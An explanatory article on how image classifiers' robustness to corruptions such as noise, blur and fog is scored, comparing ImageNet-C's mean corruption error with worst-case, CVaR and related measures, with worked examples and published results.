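# Average and worst-case robustness scores for vision models

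## How robustness to image corruptions is measured

Corruption robustness is a computer-vision model's ability to keep working when noise, blur, bad weather or compression degrades its input images. A corruption leaves the content of an image recognisable and isn't designed to fool a particular model. To measure robustness, researchers take labelled test images, make corrupted copies of several kinds and strengths, and count the model's mistakes on each set of copies. This gives dozens of scores per model. Most papers report the average and some also report the worst score, and the two can differ greatly for the same model.

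One example is Molmo2-8B, a vision-language model (a program that answers written questions about images). *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) compared it with eight others under 133 corrupted conditions. On clean images, it answered 88.4% of the questions correctly in MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual perception and reasoning. Its average accuracy drop (clean accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images) was only about 2 percentage points, and just two of the nine models did better on the benchmark's own averaged score. But in its worst condition, its accuracy fell by 33.9 points to 54.5%, the largest drop of any of the nine models. The 2-point average is calculated from the paper's results, which express each drop as a share of the accuracy a model gains from seeing the image. Molmo2-8B gains 48.4 points, and its mean drop was 4.4% of that gain.

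### ImageNet-C

Many of the tools for measuring robustness to image corruptions come from one benchmark, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images, which are separate from the training images. Each type has five fixed levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions. Algorithms generate all the corruptions and vary them randomly where possible, so each image gets its own fog cloud, for instance. The lowest severity may barely change a picture, and the highest can ruin it.

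The corruption types fall into four families. The percentages below are error rates, averaged over the five severities, for AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that the benchmark uses as its baseline.

| Family | Corruption types and AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
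| Digital | Contrast 85.3%, elastic 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% |

Most of the corruptions imitate familiar camera, lens or file faults, or the effects of weather. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens or window.

A model's score on corruptions it was trained on is poor evidence of how it will handle new ones, so ImageNet-C comes with a rule about training. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the preprint that the 2019 paper replaced, prohibits training on any of the 75 test conditions. The 2019 paper only discourages such training and asks researchers to state whether they did it. It permits ordinary cropping and mirroring, as well as other distortions such as uniform noise. ImageNet-C also provides four extra corruption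 types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a model before the test.

The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions has become hard to follow. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur and JPEG artefacts, so a model trained on them has seen some of ImageNet-C's corruption types, even if nobody intended it. Scores on benchmarks of that generation are nearing their ceiling, and Li and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether newer models generalise better or simply saw the distortions during training.

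### From error rates to one score

Scoring starts with the clean error, $E_{\text{clean}}^f$, which is the share of unaltered images for which the top guess of model $f$ is wrong. Write $E_{s,c}^f$ for the same share under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others for any model (fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does), and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by AlexNet's errors on the same images. The corruption error, or CE, is

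$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{E_{1,c}^f + E_{2,c}^f + E_{3,c}^f + E_{4,c}^f + E_{5,c}^f}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{3,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{4,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 CEs:

$$\text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c^f$$

Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

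Suppose a model gets 35%, 42%, 52%, 60% and 81% of foggy images wrong at the five severities. These error rates add up to 270, while AlexNet's add up to 409.5 (an average of 81.9%). The model's corruption error (CE) for fog is therefore 270 / 409.5, or 66%, which means it makes about two-thirds as many mistakes in fog as AlexNet. The model's five error rates are invented, but the result equals the published fog CE of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier.

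A model can earn a low mCE simply by having a low clean error. Relative CE removes that advantage by subtracting each model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The 2019 paper omits the inner brackets from this formula, so a reader could think that the clean error is subtracted once instead of five times. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) includes the brackets, and the published results match that version. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%. For fog, the bracketed formula gives (54.1 − 23.9) / (81.9 − 43.5), or 79%, which is the figure in the 2019 paper, whereas subtracting the clean error once would give 67%.

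The relative mCE is the average of the 15 relative CEs, and it can move in the opposite direction from mCE. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, while relative mCE rose from 100% to 105.0%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images mostly because it makes fewer mistakes on all images. Corruption raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

### Average case for corruptions, worst case for attacks

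Hendrycks and Dietterich chose an average deliberately. They define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

In words: draw a corruption $c$ from the set $C$ about as often as it occurs in the real world, apply it to an ordinary image $x$, and find the probability that the model still gives the right label $y$. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, for which they write

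$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, $b$ is its maximum allowed size, and the minimum is reached at the most damaging allowed change, which is called an attack.

An attacker computes a change to an image for a particular model, sometimes with full access to the model's workings, whereas a corruption such as fog doesn't depend on the model. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) observe that attacks usually stay within a tight numerical limit, which ordinary corruptions such as salt-and-pepper noise easily exceed. They also note doubts about how closely robustness to attacks is related to robustness to natural corruptions, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

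Averaging over corruptions is reasonable because corruptions such as bad weather aren't chosen to make a classifier fail. Speech-recognition researchers had already prioritized street noise, chatter and wind over adversarial audio, because these noises are always present and still cause errors. Expected accuracy is also the number a system's owner wants if the system will process many images and each mistake does about the same harm.

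mCE is only a rough estimate of that expectation, however. The definition weights corruptions by how often they occur, and mCE gives every type a weight of one-fifteenth. The two agree only if all 15 types are equally common. Drenkow and colleagues object that natural conditions "occur with widely varying frequencies and consequences". Take a model that misclassifies 90% of foggy images and 30% of images under each of the other 14 types. With equal weights its average error is 34%. For a harbour camera that gets fog in half of its degraded images, the figure would be 60%, and for a camera that never meets fog, 30%.

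Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds another weighting. AlexNet's error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, so cutting a model's error by one percentage point improves its mCE 1.6 times as much under brightness changes as under impulse noise. Drenkow and colleagues call the choice of AlexNet essentially arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that any reference model would work, even a hypothetical one that is always wrong, which would make mCE the plain average error.

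In the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, the true frequencies of corruptions were often unknown or unexamined. Fixed weights also stop researchers from choosing weights that favor their own model, and preventing such cherry-picking was one of Hendrycks and Dietterich's stated aims. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable default for comparing models, but it poorly predicts how well a model will perform in a particular place.

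A worst-case score can be measured without an attacker by testing a model under each corruption over the whole test set and reporting the lowest result, its worst-corruption accuracy. The original pairing of averages for corruptions and minimums for attacks left out this score.

### What each averaging step can hide

A single mCE contains three averages: over images, over severities and over types.

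An error rate over a set of images does not show which images fail. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) ranks images from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, by how hard a ResNet-18 classifier found them, then recomputes the mean error under corruption as it adds harder images. The error stays at zero for the easy images, starts to rise around the halfway point and climbs much faster over the last fifth. A small, difficult part of this test set has a very large effect on the score.

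Pairing each image's clean and corrupted predictions preserves some information that the average discards. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used each image's response to synthetic perturbations to predict which images would fail after being recaptured from a screen or a print. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images ranked most likely to fail contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under print recapture. Selecting images by the model's confidence on the clean version instead found 58% and 36%. But Wei and colleagues found that counts for each class are enough to compute certain reliability bounds, so whether the lost detail matters depends on how the results are used.

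When a corruption has a random element, accuracy can also be averaged over several random versions of it. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models that take several kinds of input, applies up to three random versions of the same corruption to each sample. It reports both the mean and the lowest accuracy over the versions, so that lucky draws cannot raise the mean unnoticed.

Two models can have the same CE but perform very differently at each severity. In the fog example, a second model with errors of 20%, 25%, 35%, 90% and 100% also totals 270, so its CE is also 66%. The original model gets steadily worse as the fog thickens, while the second does better in light fog but misclassifies at least 90% of images from severity four onwards. The second model is therefore the better choice if only light fog is expected and the worse choice if thick fog is expected, which can't be determined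 from CE alone.

Averaging over corruption types hides cases like Molmo2-8B's. Reporting all 15 CEs would help, but the corruption with the highest CE is not always the one that causes the most mistakes. ResNet-50's highest CE is for glass blur, but multiplying its CEs by AlexNet's errors gives an error of about 77% under impulse noise and 74% under glass blur. Its CE for impulse noise is lower because AlexNet does so badly on that corruption. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports the same effect outside vision, where the worst scenario by CE was also the worst by the benchmark's own degradation score in only a minority of cases.

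The best evidence that averaging over corruption types loses little information comes from semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) computed each model's mean and lowest scores over the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at severity three. These correlated so strongly across models that the researchers call the two scores interchangeable. This supports using the mean to rank segmentation models. However, a correlation does not give the gap between a model's mean and its minimum, which a user who must work in the worst condition needs to know.

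### Which scores researchers report

Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of robustness to natural corruptions from 2013 to 2021. Of those on image classification, 28 used accuracy, seven used mCE and two used the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. The scores they list do not include a minimum over corruptions. Many of the researchers must have had the numbers to calculate one, since 31 studies examined several categories of corruption, and Drenkow and colleagues could identify noise as the most damaging in 20 of them and blur in five. Ten studies appeared to train and test on the same corruptions, which they consider an unfair test of rare conditions.

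Wang and colleagues later gathered published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods of improving robustness. Of these methods, 18 had an mCE and 10 had a plain error rate on corrupted images, but only 3 had both. They complain that many methods do not follow a standard evaluation, which makes them hard to compare.

Researchers have also used the name mCE for several different formulas. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) drops the reference model. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) drops it too and uses only severities two and five, with a warning that the results are not comparable with published mCEs. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) averages over 19 corruption types with a reference error of 100%, and adds a version without the four noise types because its models are trained on similar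 noise. The formula in Drenkow and colleagues' review also differs from the original, because it divides by AlexNet's error at each severity before summing. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by reporting both the plain average error and the AlexNet-weighted mCE. The gap between the two measures is large. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% corresponds to a plain average error of about 61% on the same images.

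Judging from a handful of papers, reporting habits seem to have changed more in 2025 and 2026 among people who build benchmarks than among people who propose models or training methods. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image model trained without labels, relies on ImageNet-C for its claim to the best corruption robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method, lists one ImageNet-C accuracy for each of eight random seeds. These range from 34.2% to 37.6%, compared with 32.9% without the method, but they do not show whether the method lowered accuracy on any single corruption. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) adds severity curves for selected corruptions to its mean scores and ranks.

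The newer benchmarks more often report a worst-case result. Saxena and colleagues report the largest accuracy drop and the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The forecasting benchmark uses degradation in the worst scenario as a main score and mean degradation as a check. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), which deals with failing sensors, reports two averages and the lowest severity at which a model does no better than always predicting the mean.

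## What an average, a minimum and the measures between them tell you

Suppose two models are tested on the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C. Model A classifies 80% of the images correctly under every type. Model B classifies 85% correctly under 14 types but only 20% under the last, fog. B's mean accuracy is (14 × 85 + 20) / 15, or 80.7%, slightly higher than A's 80%. But B's worst-corruption accuracy is 20%, while A's is 80%. The better choice depends on how often fog occurs and how much harm a mistake in fog does.

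### How often the weak corruption has to occur

B wins on the mean because the benchmark gives fog a weight of one-fifteenth, or 6.7%. Let $p$ be the share of fog among the corrupted images that a system will actually receive, and leave the other 14 types to make up the rest. B's expected accuracy in percent is then

$$85(1-p) + 20p = 85 - 65p,$$

while A's is 80 whatever $p$ is. The two are equal at $p = 5/65$, or about 7.7%. Above that frequency A is the better model even for someone who cares only about expected accuracy.

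Equal weighting puts B's weak type just below the break-even frequency, so B's lead on the mean is fragile. If the benchmark had 12 types instead of 15, and B still failed on one of them, A would win on the mean too, by 80 to 79.6. In general, if B leads by $g$ points under the other types and trails by $l$ points under its weak one, the break-even frequency is $g/(g+l)$.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake in fog is $k$ times as harmful as any other mistake, the break-even frequency drops to $5/(5+60k)$. With $k = 10$ that is 0.8%, so A would be the better choice wherever fog affects more than about one in 120 corrupted images.

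### How low the minimum can be for a given mean

A reader who sees only a mean can still work out the worst result it allows. Write accuracies as shares between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the mean over the 15 types and $a_{\min}$ the lowest of the 15. The accuracies add up to $15m$. The 14 types other than the weakest can contribute at most 1 each, so the weakest must supply the rest:

$$a_{\min} \ge 15m - 14.$$

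With 15 conditions, a mean of 95% therefore allows a minimum of 25%. If the mean is 93.3% or lower, the model could fail on every image of one type. The guarantee weakens as the number of conditions grows. With 133 conditions, as in the vision-language benchmark of Saxena and colleagues, accuracy in one of them could be zero even if the mean is 99.2%.

The minimum is just as uninformative about the mean. If a model's lowest accuracy across 15 corruption types is 20%, its mean could be anywhere from 20% to 94.7%.

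Real models are usually far from these extremes, because a model that performs well under one corruption tends to perform well under others, as the segmentation results of Agnihotri and colleagues suggest. The mean alone, however, implies only the bound.

### Failing on the same images or on different ones

Worst-corruption accuracy is itself an average over images. A stricter score is the per-image worst case, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every corruption. The three scores always come in the same order:

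$$\text{per-image worst case} \;\le\; \text{worst-corruption accuracy} \;\le\; \text{mean accuracy}.$$

To prove this, let $z_{i,c}$ be 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly under corruption $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. An image passes the per-image test only if its lowest $z_{i,c}$ is 1. That lowest value can't exceed $z_{i,c}$ for any particular $c$, so averaging over $N$ images gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{c'} z_{i,c'} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,c} \quad \text{for every } c.$$

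The right-hand side is the model's accuracy under corruption $c$. The inequality holds for every corruption, including the weakest, which proves the first half. The second half is true because the lowest of several numbers can't exceed their average.

Suppose a test has ten images and three corruptions. Noise makes the model misclassify images 1 and 2, blur images 3 and 4, and fog images 5 and 6. Accuracy is 80% under each corruption, so the mean and the minimum are both 80%. The model classifies only images 7 to 10 correctly under all three corruptions, so the per-image worst case is 40%. If all three corruptions had instead made the model misclassify images 1 and 2, the per-image worst case would be 80%, but the mean and the minimum would be the same as before.

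If the mean accuracy over 15 types is $m$, the per-image worst case has the same lower bound as the minimum, $15m - 14$, because each image that fails the test accounts for at least one of the model's mistakes. With a mean of 95%, up to 75% of the images could fail on at least one type.

The choice between the two worst-case scores depends on the use. An operator needs the worst-corruption accuracy to know how many objects a camera will recognise in the single worst condition, and the per-image worst case to know how many road signs a system can read in all weathers. The per-image score is also the usual one for attacks, since an attacker can pick a different change for every image.

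### The minimum as a guarantee

The minimum has one property that no fixed average has: it holds for any mixture of the tested conditions. Let $a_c$ be the model's accuracy under corruption $c$, and $w_c$ the share of that corruption at some real location, so that the shares add up to 1. Accuracy at that location is

$$\sum_c w_c a_c \;\ge\; a_{\min}\sum_c w_c = a_{\min}.$$

Accuracy is lowest when the mixture contains only the weakest type, and it then equals the minimum. Model A will score 80% on any mixture of the 15 types, whereas B can score anywhere between 20% and 85%. Accuracy is therefore guaranteed to be at least the minimum, even if the frequencies of the types are unknown or change. In medicine, for example, the combinations of tests that doctors order can shift as clinical practice evolves (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with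 Group Robustness*).

The guarantee covers only mixtures in which each image has one of the tested corruptions, so it does not apply to an image with both fog and sensor noise. It also assumes that the fog at the new location resembles the fog in the test. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, study this assumption for groups of images instead of corruptions. They find that methods designed to protect the worst group fail when the images inside a small group change, even if the change comes only from splitting the training and test data differently.

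A minimum also depends on how many conditions the tester includes, because adding one can lower the minimum but never raise it. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) warns that worst-group scores therefore drop as the number of groups grows, especially when each group has so few images that its measured accuracy is noisy.

### Evidence from groups of photographs

Experiments on groups of photographs show that ordinary training can produce large gaps between a good average and a bad minimum, like the one in the A and B example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50 on two image collections in which the correct label usually appeared with an irrelevant feature. They measured average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is like worst-corruption accuracy but takes the minimum over groups of images instead of corruption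 types.

One collection, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the groups are the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. For the other collection, Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

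With standard training, the model's average accuracy on CelebA was 94.8%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. Even in its worst group, the model classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly, so it had fit the small groups in training but didn't generalize well to new images from them.

An average barely changes when a model fails on a small group. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so in a test set with the same mix, a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one point of average accuracy. Average and worst-group accuracy can also change by very different amounts when the training procedure changes. On Waterbirds, stopping training after one pass through the data lowered the standard model's average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%.

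Sagawa and colleagues also tried to raise the minimum directly with a training method called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, while group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group. During training, it increases the weights of groups with high losses, so that images from those groups have more effect on the model's updates.

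With the usual training settings, this did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which stayed at 41.1%. When a model already fits every training image perfectly, no group has a high loss left to reduce. The method worked once the researchers stopped the network from memorizing its training data, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The table gives results after they tuned each method, including a simpler one that shows the model images from all groups equally often.

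| Training method | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 47.8% | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal weight for each group | 92.9% | 83.3% | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst CelebA group by 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 2 points. The choice between it and the standard model is similar to the choice between A and B, and it also has a break-even frequency. If blond men are the standard model's worst group and the other three groups keep their relative sizes, the group DRO model has the higher expected accuracy once blond men make up about 5% of the photographs, roughly six times their share in the training data.

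Most of the worst-group improvement in the table came from giving the groups equal weight, which is a way of optimizing a mean. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) similarly reports that mean accuracy over equally weighted groups correlates positively with worst-group accuracy, and that raising the mean also raised the minimum. A mean that gives rare conditions a fair weight can therefore be a usable training target, but it isn't reliable on every task. On a text task in the same study by Sagawa and colleagues, equal weighting left worst-group accuracy at 64.8%, slightly below standard training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

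These experiments concern hair colour and backgrounds, so they don't measure how large the gaps are for fog or blur. But they show that a network with an excellent average can fail on most images of one kind, even with ordinary training and no attacker.

### The mean of the worst types

Some scores fall between the mean and the minimum because they average only a model's weakest results. One example is the average accuracy over the five corruption types on which the model does worst. For B this is (20 + 4 × 85) / 5, or 72%. For A it is 80%, the same as its mean and minimum.

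| Types included | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 80% | 80.7% |
| Worst 10 | 80% | 78.5% |
| Worst 5 | 80% | 72% |
| Worst 3 | 80% | 63.3% |
| Worst 1 | 80% | 20% |

In finance this measure is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to choose investment portfolios with small losses in bad times. For error rates $e_c$ and a worst fraction $\alpha$ of the types, their approach leads to the formula

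$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{15}\sum_c \max(e_c - \eta,\, 0)\right\}.$$

The number $\eta$ is a threshold, and only errors above it count towards the sum. For B's worst third, the best threshold is 15%, its error rate on the 14 easier types. Fog exceeds it by 65 points, so the formula gives 15 + 3 × 65/15 = 28% error, which is the 72% accuracy from before. The formula also works when $\alpha$ doesn't correspond to a whole number of types, and a computer can minimize it efficiently.

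CVaR also provides a guarantee, because it equals the worst average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses this fact. For 15 equally weighted types, the mean of the worst five is the lowest possible accuracy as long as no single type accounts for more than one-fifth of the images. An operator who doesn't know how often fog or any other type occurs, but is sure that none affects more than 20% of the corrupted images, can count on at least 72% from B. The minimum is a lower bound for any mix of the types, while the plain mean assumes that they are equally common.

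B's mean over its worst 13 types is exactly 80%, which ties with A. In that mean, fog has a weight of 1/13, or 7.7%, which is the break-even frequency given earlier.

Li and colleagues developed their method for cases in which nobody can list the relevant groups in advance. In a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, errors varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone. A tester can set the size of the smallest group that needs protection, 5% of patients in their example, instead of naming the groups. Alternatively, the tester can set a maximum acceptable loss and calculate how large a subpopulation must be to guarantee that the model stays within it. If the requirement is 75% accuracy, A meets it for subpopulations of any size, but B is guaranteed to meet it only for those that cover at least 43% of the test.

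CVaR is less sensitive than the minimum to a single result, which can help when that result is noisy. For this reason, *Stylized Meta-Album* recommends a score based on the three worst groups. In the paper's most varied setting, choosing between trained models by this score nearly always led to better results than choosing by the single worst group.

### Ignoring a small share of failures

CVaR includes the worst results in its average, but another measure leaves out a fixed share of them and reports the worst of the rest. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose this for models that must work in many settings, such as wildlife cameras at different sites or scanners in different hospitals. They use the loss that a model stays below in, say, 90% of settings. They argue that training for the average can produce a model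 that does badly in many settings, and that training for the worst setting sacrifices too much performance to guard against an event that will probably never happen.

When the list of conditions is short, a small change in level can make this score jump. B reaches 85% on 14 of 15 types (93.3%), so it scores 85% and beats A at a level of 90%, but scores 20% and loses badly at 95%. B's score at the 90% level would still be 85% if its accuracy in fog were zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prefer CVaR partly because it reflects how large the losses beyond such a cut-off are.

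Eastwood and colleagues estimate a smooth curve from the observed settings, and its tail extends beyond the worst of them. Unlike a plain minimum, the curve allows for the possibility that a new setting could be worse than any in the test.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, apply the same idea to changes of a single image. They draw random changes $\delta$ from a known distribution and count image $x$ as robust if the model $f$ gives the right label $y$ for nearly all of them:

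$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta) = y\right] \ge 1 - \rho.$$

The tolerance $\rho$ is the share of changes under which an image may fail and still pass overall, and the model's score is the share of images that pass. With a tolerance of zero and a finite list of changes that can all occur, the score equals the per-image worst case. In the ten-image example, with the three corruptions equally likely, the score is 40% at zero tolerance. It rises to 100% at a tolerance of one-third, because no image fails under more than one of the three corruptions. A generous tolerance can therefore give a higher score than the mean.

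Robey and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 with small random changes to every pixel, and also with attacks of the same maximum size. The three models below rank in a different order in every column. Adversarial training, in the second row, means training on attacked images.

| Training method | Average over random changes | Images robust at 1% tolerance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
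| Standard | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The paper's own method is the best of the three against random changes and the worst against attacks. That is acceptable if the changes are random. If someone is trying to fool the model, the 88.55% score gives no assurance, because the attacker will look for the 1% of changes that the score leaves out.

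They also offer a mathematical reason why allowing a few failures can sacrifice much less accuracy than ruling them all out. In a simplified problem with two bell-shaped clouds of data points in $d$ dimensions, the best linear classifier that must withstand every change of limited size loses an amount of accuracy that doesn't vanish as $d$ grows. If it may fail on any fixed positive share of changes, however small, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, because random changes in many dimensions rarely point in the one direction that pushes a data point towards the wrong class. This argument doesn't transfer to a list of 15 corruptions, where each type, such as fog, makes up 6.7% of the list and so isn't rare.

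The score also requires choosing a distribution for the random changes, which raises the same problem as choosing weights for a mean. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown.

### A sliding scale from mean to maximum

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, suggested a single formula that runs from one extreme to the other. They write that critics find the worst case focused "too much" on rare events and the average case "not robust enough", and that most people probably want something between the two. Their score for a loss $\ell$ under random changes $\delta$ is

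$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\ell(\delta)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average. A higher power gives large losses more weight, and as $q$ goes to infinity the score approaches the maximum loss. For B's error rates over the 15 corruption types, the formula gives 19.3% at $q = 1$, 25.2% at $q = 2$, 61.0% at $q = 10$ and 80% in the limit. A's score is 20% at every $q$, so A already has the lower error at $q = 2$.

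Rice and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 in this way, again with small random changes to the pixels. At $q = 1$, a model trained on randomly changed images had a loss of 0.405, and an adversarially trained one had 0.733. At $q = 100$, the order reversed, with losses of 1.490 and 0.743. A reader who saw only the average and the maximum could tell that the order reverses, but not at what value of $q$.

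Scores at high values of $q$ are hard to estimate because random draws seldom hit the most damaging changes. For a standard model at $q = 1{,}000$, simple random sampling gave an estimate of 1.216, while a method that searches more often where losses are high gave 4.991. An attack reached 18.142, so the true maximum is at least that high. This difficulty disappears with 15 corruption types, because a tester can run them all. Robey and colleagues also object that $q$ has no clear practical meaning. A $q$ of 10 is harder to explain to a system's owner than a tolerance of 1%.

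### When each score is the right one

The case for the mean is strongest when a system processes many images, the mistakes do similar harm and we know how often each corruption occurs. Suppose a sorting facility photographs 1,000 items a day, all the images are corrupted in some way, and fog on the lens affects 20 of them. Model A makes 200 mistakes a day. Model B makes 16 mistakes on the foggy images and 147 on the other 980, for a total of 163. Choosing A for its better minimum would lead to 37 more mistakes a day.

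Ranking models by their minimum can also put the wrong one first. If model C scores 99% on 14 types and 79% on the last, its worst-corruption accuracy is one point below A's. But A has the higher expected accuracy only if C's weak type makes up more than 95% of the images. A developer who cares only about the minimum also has no reason to improve accuracy on the other 14 types.

The minimum is useful when nobody knows how often each condition will occur, or when some failures are unacceptable. If a manufacturer sells a camera worldwide, some customers will live in places with far more fog than the benchmark assumes, and B will work badly for them however high its mean score is. Li and colleagues connect worst-group evaluation with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. The connection fits when a condition the model handles poorly always affects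 the same people, but it is harder to apply to a brief fault that affects everyone equally often.

Another reason to look at the minimum is that failures can arrive together. Suppose the 2% of fog at the sorting facility comes as whole foggy days, about seven a year, and the staff can correct 300 mistakes a day. On a clear day model A makes 200 mistakes and model B makes 150, so the staff can correct them all with either model. On a foggy day A still makes 200, but B makes 800, and 500 of those go uncorrected. B makes fewer mistakes over the year, but that doesn't help on foggy days because the staff can't save spare capacity from clear ones.

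However, a low minimum does not necessarily mean that a model is badly trained. Konti and colleagues point out that some groups are inherently harder to predict, so training to reduce the highest loss may waste effort on a group that can't improve. They subtract an estimate of the best achievable loss from each group's loss and focus on the group with the largest difference. Suppose a model scores 40% under heavy noise, where the best possible score is 45%, and 60% under changed brightness, where the best possible score is 90%. A developer guided by the minimum would work on noise, where the model can gain at most 5 points, rather than brightness, where it can gain 30. A buyer should still look at the 40%, because mistakes do the same harm whether or not a better model could have avoided them.

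## Image classifiers tested one corruption at a time

Real classifiers are uneven too, like the invented models A and B. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but its CE is 57% for brightness, meaning it makes 57% as many mistakes as AlexNet on brightened images, and 89% for glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass.

### The first ImageNet-C results

These figures come from the first published ImageNet-C scores, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich compared seven networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. The last two columns below come from multiplying each corruption error (CE) by AlexNet's average error for that corruption. The published CEs are whole percentages, so the results are accurate to about half a point.

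| Model | Clean error | mCE | Highest CE | Average error, all 15 types | Error under impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 134% (JPEG) | 82.1% | 96.9% |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% (all) | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 107% (pixelation) | 73.8% | 92.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 102% (pixelation) | 70.2% | 87.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 91% (impulse, glass) | 66.9% | 84.0% |
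| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 94% (glass, elastic) | 64.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 89% (glass) | 61.0% | 76.6% |

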